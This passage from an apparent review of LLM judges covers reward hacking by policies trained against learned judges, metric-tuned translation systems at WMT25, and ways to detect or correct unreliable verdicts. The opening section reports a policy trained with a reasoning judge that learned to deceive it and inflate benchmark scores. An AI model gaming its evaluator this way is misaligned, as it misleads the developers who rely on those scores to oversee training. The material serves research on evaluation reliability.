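Imitating the gold judge's reasoning mattered more than reasoning itself. Some judges learned to reason through reinforcement learning without seeing the gold judge's reasoning. At 4 billion parameters, this lowered agreement by less than a point, but the gold judge's scores for the policies again fell. The length of the reasoning also mattered. The full version wrote about 980 tokens (words or pieces of words) before each score, compared with about 200 for the medium version and 43 for the short one.

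The researchers conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning makes a judge more effective, and that detailed supervision may be critical. Another reading is that a judge trained to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning also reproduces its weaknesses, so an output that the copy scores too highly is likely to be scored too highly by the original. A judge trained differently has different weaknesses, and when a policy exploits those, the gold judge detects the flaws and gives lower scores. On this reading, the falling scores were the more trustworthy result. The experiment cannot show how much any of the policies really improved, because people did not rate their answers systematically.

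Three smaller tests help rule out simpler explanations. While training the Llama policy with the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, the team penalised it for moving away from its starting point, but none of the four penalty strengths they tried prevented reward hacking, in line with the 2022 result. When the judge was an ordinary Qwen3-4B, asked to reason but not trained as a judge, its scores quickly began to rise while the gold judge's scores improved little. With judges of only 1.7 billion parameters, written reasoning made the decline milder but did not prevent it.

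Comparing answers instead of scoring them did not help either. On the fixed test, pairwise judges with 8 billion parameters matched the gold judge's choice 90.0% of the time without reasoning and 94.8% with it. The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge again showed severe reward hacking. The one trained with the reasoning judge again learned to deceive, and more effectively than before. On Arena-Hard, with the benchmark's correction for style, it scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard requests, where o3 scored 86.8%. Without the correction, it scored 99.2% and 97.2%, well ahead of every other model listed.

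The researchers suggest training judges on adversarial answers, updating the judges' instructions as training goes on, and combining several judges. They did not test these remedies, but research in machine translation provides some evidence on combining judges.

### Translation systems tuned to metrics

Many developers of translation systems now use learned metrics as a training reward or to choose among candidate translations. Human ratings from the WMT competition provide a check that gold-judge experiments lack.

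In August 2025, before the human ratings were ready, the organisers published an automatic ranking, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025). They warned that developers had optimised some systems for the metrics used in the ranking, which could inflate those systems' scores. To limit the problem, they averaged five evaluators for most language pairs: three learned metrics (MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi) and two prompted general language models. They noted that this might not be enough, because learned metrics tend to agree with one another and developers can tune systems to language-model judges too.

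The human ratings supported the warning. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people rated. Its developers had trained it with rewards from a larger version of XCOMET and from a prompted language model. People rated at least one competitor significantly higher in 13 of those 15 pairs, all except English to Italian and English to Korean. The table shows English to Italian and some of the 13. A range of ranks means that the ratings did not clearly separate the systems, and the human translation is ranked as a competitor.

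| From English into | Automatic rank | Human rank | Human score | Best system's human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Estonian | 1 | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT's collapse in Egyptian Arabic probably happened mainly because it wrote in Modern Standard Arabic, an error that learned metrics tend to miss, rather than because it was trained on metrics. Elsewhere, the metrics exaggerated its lead, but it was still a good system. It was the best of the small open systems in 10 language pairs, so training on metrics did not ruin its translations.

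The separate scores for English to Czech suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead came from the learned metrics. It scored higher than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three, including MetricX and CometKiwi, which its developers did not list among their training rewards. Both prompted judges scored Gemini slightly higher, as did the human raters. Tuning to one learned metric may therefore raise a system's scores on others, which would make averaging them less of a safeguard. But this is one language pair, and there is no version of Shy-hunyuan-MT trained without metrics for comparison. Kocmi and colleagues say only that the training may explain the discrepancy.

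Another entry, CommandA-WMT, allows a closer comparison. It is a version of Cohere's general language model, Command A, that its developers tuned for the competition. It also selects among several candidate translations, a technique that the organisers had said automatic ranking could unfairly favour. People rated both Command A and CommandA-WMT in eight language pairs, six of which appear below. On the automatic scale, 1 is best.

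| Language pair | Automatic result, original → tuned | Human score, original → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 → 1.3 | 86.4 → 88.7 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 → 3.9 | 84.0 → 86.3 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 → 2.6 | 73.2 → 75.5 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |

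The automatic result improved in all eight pairs, and the human score improved in six of them, so most of the tuning's effect was real, at least in direction. In the other two, the human score fell slightly for German and sharply for Egyptian Arabic, although the automatic ranking showed a clear improvement for both. The choice of dialect may again explain much of the Arabic result.

Human ratings are a better standard than a gold model, but raters can disagree. The correlation between raters who scored the same control translations ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. It was only 0.28 for Japanese, so small differences in the Japanese ranking deserve little weight.

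Automatic scores also influenced which systems people rated. The budget covered human evaluation of about 18 systems per language pair. The organisers chose these mainly by automatic rank, and the rest kept their automatic rank as the official result. A system tuned to metrics could therefore displace a better one, which would then have no human rating to reveal the mistake.

The organisers changed this procedure for 2026. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would evaluate every system, with no preselection by automatic metrics. The WMT (2026) task page allowed exceptions for broken systems and, if there were extremely many entries, for the weakest large or closed ones. To make the work affordable, the organisers planned to choose which translations people should rate next as the evaluation went on. They also decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking.

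## Detecting unreliable verdicts and correcting for them

Few users of an evaluator can afford human ratings for every output, but they can look for signs that a particular verdict is unreliable and use a small number of human labels to correct an average score.

### Confidence and escalation

A language model produces its verdict by assigning a probability to every possible next token, so each verdict comes with a rough measure of confidence. A judge that gives "A" 95% and "B" 5% is more confident than one that gives them 60% and 40%. Entropy expresses this as a number:

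entropy = −(sum of p × log p over the possible tokens)

It is 0.20 for the 95–5 split and 0.67 for the 60–40 split, so lower entropy means more confidence.

In the 2024 version of their study of fine-tuned judges, Huang and colleagues averaged the entropy over all the tokens in a judge's output. To isolate the confidence that came from judge training, they subtracted the same average for the model the judge was fine-tuned from. Their scheme, CascadedEval, kept the judge's verdicts on the more confident half of the cases and sent the rest to GPT-4.

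| Accuracy (%) | SALAD-Bench | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM alone | 82.8 | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 69.7 |
| JudgeLM, with half sent to GPT-4 | 96.4 | 84.5 | 75.1 | 54.1 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4 alone | 98.8 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 78.9 |

The scheme came close to GPT-4's accuracy at half the cost. But sending a random half of the cases to GPT-4 would have raised average accuracy to about 74.3%, midway between the two judges' scores. Choosing cases by confidence therefore added about 3.2 points, and the rest of the gain came from having GPT-4 judge half the cases. The split was almost the same for Auto-J. Subtracting the original model's entropy made little difference. Averaged over the four tests, JudgeLM was 79.6% accurate on its more confident half with plain entropy and 79.1% with the subtraction.

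This kind of confidence can be useful for ranking cases without being a guide to how many are wrong. On Auto-J's test, JudgeLM matched the human labels on only 56% of the pairs in the half where it was more confident.

Judges can be more confident when they are wrong, as Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) found in *Opening LLM Judges*. They studied 64 open evaluators and ran 50 of them, all judge models, on eight sets of paired answers. They dropped the least confident verdicts step by step and averaged the accuracy of the remaining verdicts across the steps. On LLMBar's misleading pairs this average was 0.431, below the judges' accuracy of 0.456 on all of those pairs. Escalating the least confident verdicts to a stronger judge would therefore have tended to miss the ones most likely to be wrong.

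### Predicting which verdicts depend on answer order

Users who can run a judge on their own computers can also examine its activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a text. A probe is a small separate model that predicts something from those numbers. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, trained probes to predict whether a judge would change its choice if the two answers swapped places. The probe needs only one run of each pair instead of two:

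P(flip) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations just before the verdict. The weights w and the constant b come from training on pairs shown to the judge in both orders, which needs no human labels.

The team tested four small judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of paired answers with known verdicts. Judgments that would flip matched the known verdict 47–51% of the time, close to chance, compared with 60–69% for the other pairs. The team then applied the probes unchanged to 1,802 comparisons from MT-Bench.

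| Judge | Verdicts that flip, JudgeBench (%) | AUROC, JudgeBench | Verdicts that flip, MT-Bench (%) | AUROC, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4 | 0.640 | 37.9 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5 | 0.762 | 17.2 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3 | 0.850 | 17.3 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3 | 0.621 | 19.2 | 0.734 |

AUROC is the probability that the probe assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen pair that flips than to a randomly chosen pair that does not. Guessing gives 0.5. On JudgeBench, a predictor that combined the judge's stated confidence, its output probabilities, the answers' lengths and the judge's choice had an AUROC of 0.508 to 0.776. The probe had a higher AUROC for every judge.

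The ranking carried over to MT-Bench better than the predicted probabilities did. Qwen3-1.7B's probe had a Brier score (the average squared error of its predicted probabilities) of 0.234, almost the same as the 0.235 from predicting that model's overall MT-Bench flip rate of 37.9% for every pair. Only Qwen3-8B's probe was clearly better than the equivalent baseline, at 0.110 against 0.143. A user would therefore have to run some of the new pairs in both orders to decide what predicted risk justifies a second run.

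Shaik and colleagues did not test such a policy or measure how many judgments it would save. They also left out a quarter of the MT-Bench comparisons because at least one judge had not followed the required output format. Even a perfect prediction of flips would miss many errors, since 31–40% of the verdicts that did not flip were wrong.

### Predicting what people prefer

Mukherjee and Sitaram trained probes for a harder task, predicting which answer people had preferred. On LLMBar's misleading pairs, their best probe matched the human labels 84.6% of the time. The judges' own verdicts matched 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both answer orders.

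Much of this gain came from length, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9% on these pairs. When the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%. This was still well above the 50.7% from a probe trained on shuffled labels, so the activations contained information about quality that the verdicts did not reflect.

Across the eight benchmarks, a simpler probe gained most where length alone predicted the human label well. On JudgeBench, where length did not help predict the label, it scored 54.0%, slightly below the 54.5% from averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders. The probes also gave no advantage on two sets of answers that judges scored one at a time.

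These probes did not carry over well between benchmarks. The accuracy of a probe trained on LLMBar fell by 29 points on RewardBench 2. When the researchers left out each of eight benchmarks in turn and trained on others, the probe beat the judge's own verdict on only one. Training on several datasets together produced a small gain of about three points on an unseen one.

This is consistent with the successful transfer from JudgeBench to MT-Bench, because the probes in the two studies predict different things. Whether a verdict will flip is a property of the judge, so the same probe can work on many kinds of question if the judge's activations look similar whenever it finds two answers hard to separate. Which answer people prefer also depends on the people and the questions. A probe that learns from LLMBar to favour short answers will make systematic mistakes wherever longer answers are better.

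The measures also differ. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, while accuracy also depends on the cut-off, so a change of dataset can lower accuracy without changing AUROC. The evidence for transfer is also narrower, covering four judges and one change of benchmark.

In practice, a preference probe needs human labels from the data it will be used on. With 256 labels per benchmark, a probe raised average accuracy across three benchmarks from 55.0% to 63.4%, while light fine-tuning of the judge raised it to 72.4%. The probe takes much less compute and leaves the judge unchanged, but a user who already has the labels may get higher accuracy by fine-tuning.

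### Estimating the risk of a panel's verdict

Several judges can vote on each item, but the safety audits found that judges can be nearly unanimous and wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, propose a risk score for single verdicts, SCUR, that looks beyond the vote. It needs no human labels and combines three warning signs:

- uncertainty, which is high when the panel as a whole does not clearly favour either answer;
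- mismatch, which is high when the judges are unsure or when a judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' responses predict;
- sensitivity, which is high when verdicts depend on the order of the answers or the wording of the rubric.

SCUR converts each sign into a percentile by comparing the item with other unlabelled items from the same benchmark. With the percentiles written as fractions u, m and s, the score is:

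risk = 1 − [(1 − u)(1 − m)(1 − s)]^(1/3)

One LLMBar item had values of 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which give a risk of 0.794. On an item from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences, all the judges chose the wrong answer. The item's uncertainty and mismatch were unremarkable, but its sensitivity was among the highest in the dataset, and its risk was 0.967.

The table shows the majority vote's error rate on all test items and on the half with the lowest estimated risk. The middle column uses a simpler risk estimate, the entropy of the panel's average probability.

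| Majority vote wrong (%) | All items | Safest half, by entropy | Safest half, by SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3 | 22.9 | 19.5 |
| HaluEval | 19.4 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| MMLU | 23.0 | 7.9 | 6.2 |
| LLMBar | 37.1 | 29.0 | 23.8 |
| LLMEval² | 21.0 | 19.0 | 16.0 |

Simple entropy removes many of the errors, and SCUR removes a few more. The results in the last two rows are less certain because those tests used only 83 and 40 items. When at least 80% of the judges agreed, SCUR also separated right from wrong verdicts better than the simpler measures did.

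Ba and colleagues warn that a verdict with a low score can still be wrong, since the judges may share a bias. If they all prefer confident wording in either order and under every rubric, none of the three signs will reveal it. The team also fitted the method separately to each benchmark, so the results do not show that a fitted version works on new data. And because the score is built from percentiles, half of any dataset will be ranked as safer than the rest even if most of its verdicts are wrong, so human labels are needed to find out how many are wrong.

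### Correcting an average

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers are acceptable. People label a random sample, and the judge scores both this sample and a much larger set of unlabelled answers. The corrected estimate is:

corrected average = judge's average on the unlabelled items + average of (human label − judge's score) on the labelled items

Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 5,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 labelled answers, it accepts 72% and humans accept 60%, so its acceptance rate is 12 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate for the unlabelled answers is 70% + (60% − 72%) = 58%.

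Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The judge's bias appears in the two parts of the formula with opposite signs, so it cancels on average, however large it is. Unlike the correction in the Coin Flip audit, this method accounts for missed harm as well as false alarms, because the labelled sample includes answers the judge passed as well as answers it flagged.

The uncertainty has two sources:

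variance = (variance of the judge's scores / number of unlabelled items) + (variance of human label − judge's score / number of labelled items)

For a large sample, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this variance. In the example, the margin depends on how often the judge and the human labellers disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20% of the labelled answers, with the judge too generous on 16% and too strict on 4%.

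| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.70 | ±0.013 |
| 200 human labels alone | 0.60 | ±0.068 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.58 | ±0.061 |
| Corrected estimate, judge weighted by 0.61 | 0.59 | ±0.056 |

The judge alone gives by far the smallest margin of error, but its estimate is centred on the wrong value. The 5,000 extra verdicts make the corrected estimate only slightly more precise than the human labels alone. A million more would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled answers.

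With 30% disagreement, the margin of the plain correction would be ±0.075, wider than if the judge were ignored. The method in the last row of the table avoids this by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight wherever they appear in the formula. A weight of 0 ignores the judge and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. With the best weight, using the judge cannot make the estimate less precise, but in practice users have to estimate that weight from the labelled sample.

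The method works only if the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being evaluated. Suppose the 200 labels came from news summaries but the 5,000 answers are medical summaries, which the judge scores 0.30 too high on average. The true average would then be 0.40, but the corrected estimate would still be 0.58 ± 0.06, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error. Old labels may not fit a new domain, or even a new model in the same domain, since a judge may overrate one model's answers more than another's.

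### Other corrections

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. The simplest calculation of this kind is:

true share of good answers = (share accepted − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The true positive rate is the share of good answers that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts 90% of good answers, 40% of bad ones and 70% overall, the true share of good answers is (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.60. This correction remains valid when a new model gives more good answers than the last, provided the judge's acceptance rates for good and bad answers stay the same. These rates often change, as Zhou and colleagues found when the same checker judged weaker and stronger models. The 2026 method has an extension for judges whose accuracy varies across kinds of output.

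Another approach is to correct for a judge's known preference, such as one for longer answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that this can make results worse. On the summaries in SummEval, length correlated with human scores at 0.79, and correcting for it made the best summaries harder to identify. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each request, ranked by GPT-4, the method found 52% of the top two answers with the correction, down from 58% without it. The correction did help on LLMBar, where the human labels do not reflect the judge's preference for length. A user needs some human labels to tell whether the correction will help.

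### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

How many human labels can a judge replace? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved an upper limit for yes-or-no scores. They start from a general bound:

value of each human label ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. If ρ² is 0.5, using the judge can at most halve the number of true labels needed for the same precision, however many verdicts it supplies. This bound applies to every unbiased method that uses only the scores and doesn't model how they depend on the individual prompt.

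Their main theorem states when ρ² cannot exceed 0.5:

if 0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with the truth ≤ evaluated model's true score, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are right at most 90% of the time, the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. This result assumes that the labelled items are a random sample from the same data as the rest.

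A good judge helps little when most of the answers it grades are right, because many of its rejections are then mistakes. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge grades 90% of both the right and the wrong answers correctly, it rejects 90 wrong answers and 90 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, ρ², is 0.39, so adding the judge's verdicts to 200 human labels gives about the same precision as 328 human labels alone.

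The condition compares how well the judge checks answers with how well the model produces them, which makes most sense when the two tasks are about equally hard. If checking is much easier, as it may be with a reference answer, the judge can be more accurate than the model and the limit no longer applies. Even then, large savings are not guaranteed. In the earlier example, the judge agreed with people 80% of the time and the model scored 60%, but ρ² was 0.34, so each label was worth about 1.5 labels used without the judge.

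In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. They also showed that a judge's uncorrected rankings can be wrong even when its agreement with the truth is high. A judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10, so it might reverse the order of two models that are almost 20 points apart. Unless something else is known about its errors, a judge would have to agree with the truth more than 99% of the time to reliably rank two models that are two points apart.

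A judge that is weaker than the models it ranks can completely reverse their ranking. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the judge's own answers serve as the key, and every model correctly answers all the questions that the judge does. The models then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, so each additional correct answer lowers a model's score.

### Savings measured in translation

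Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied the same correction to translation metrics in August 2026. They estimated the difference in human score between two translation systems, using six datasets from the 2022 to 2024 WMT competitions. With a large unlabelled set, the formula is:

share of human labels saved = (correlation between human and metric differences)²

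Each difference is between the two systems' scores for the same source text. A 50% saving is equivalent to the doubling in the theorem, although the theorem covers yes-or-no scores for one model.

The correlations averaged only 0.17 to 0.25 across all metrics and pairs of systems, depending on the dataset. A correlation of that size saves 3% to 6% of the labels. The best metrics save more. MetricX, for example, narrowed the margin of error considerably more than BLEU did.

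The correlations with the scores of single systems were higher, at 0.27 to 0.43. Part of that agreement probably reflects the difficulty of the source text, because people and metrics both tend to score translations of hard sentences lower. Taking the difference between two systems' scores removes this shared part. Rating both systems on the same texts is still better, because using different texts increased the variance of the corrected estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

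Correction only modestly reduces the number of human labels needed, but uncorrected scores were much less reliable. Gao and colleagues repeatedly drew samples from the full human ratings and checked whether each 95% interval contained the true difference. Intervals based only on GEMBA, a prompted judge, did so about 30% of the time, compared with close to 95% for the corrected intervals, which were also narrower than those from human labels alone. With very small labelled samples, however, the usual formula can overstate certainty. In simulations, a permutation test was more reliable. It randomly reverses the signs of the differences to see how large a gap chance could produce.

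### Single verdicts and training rewards

These methods correct averages but not individual verdicts, so a judge that accepts an empty reply still accepts it after the correction. In the worked example, the developer learns that the judge's scores are too high by about 0.12 on average, but not which answers it should have rejected. Decisions about individual answers require a better judge, such as one trained on adversarial examples, or human review of the cases most likely to be wrong.

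The correction also does not make a judge safe to use as a training reward. Subtracting 0.12 from every score leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so training still rewards whatever the judge overrates. Training also changes the answers, which makes the labelled sample out of date.

A developer can still use the method to monitor training if people periodically label a fresh random sample of the policy's answers. If the judge's average rises from 0.70 to 0.90 while the corrected average stays near 0.58, the policy is probably exploiting the judge. With 200 labels at each check, the margin of error is about six points, so a gap this large would be clear, but a slight decline in quality could be too small to detect.
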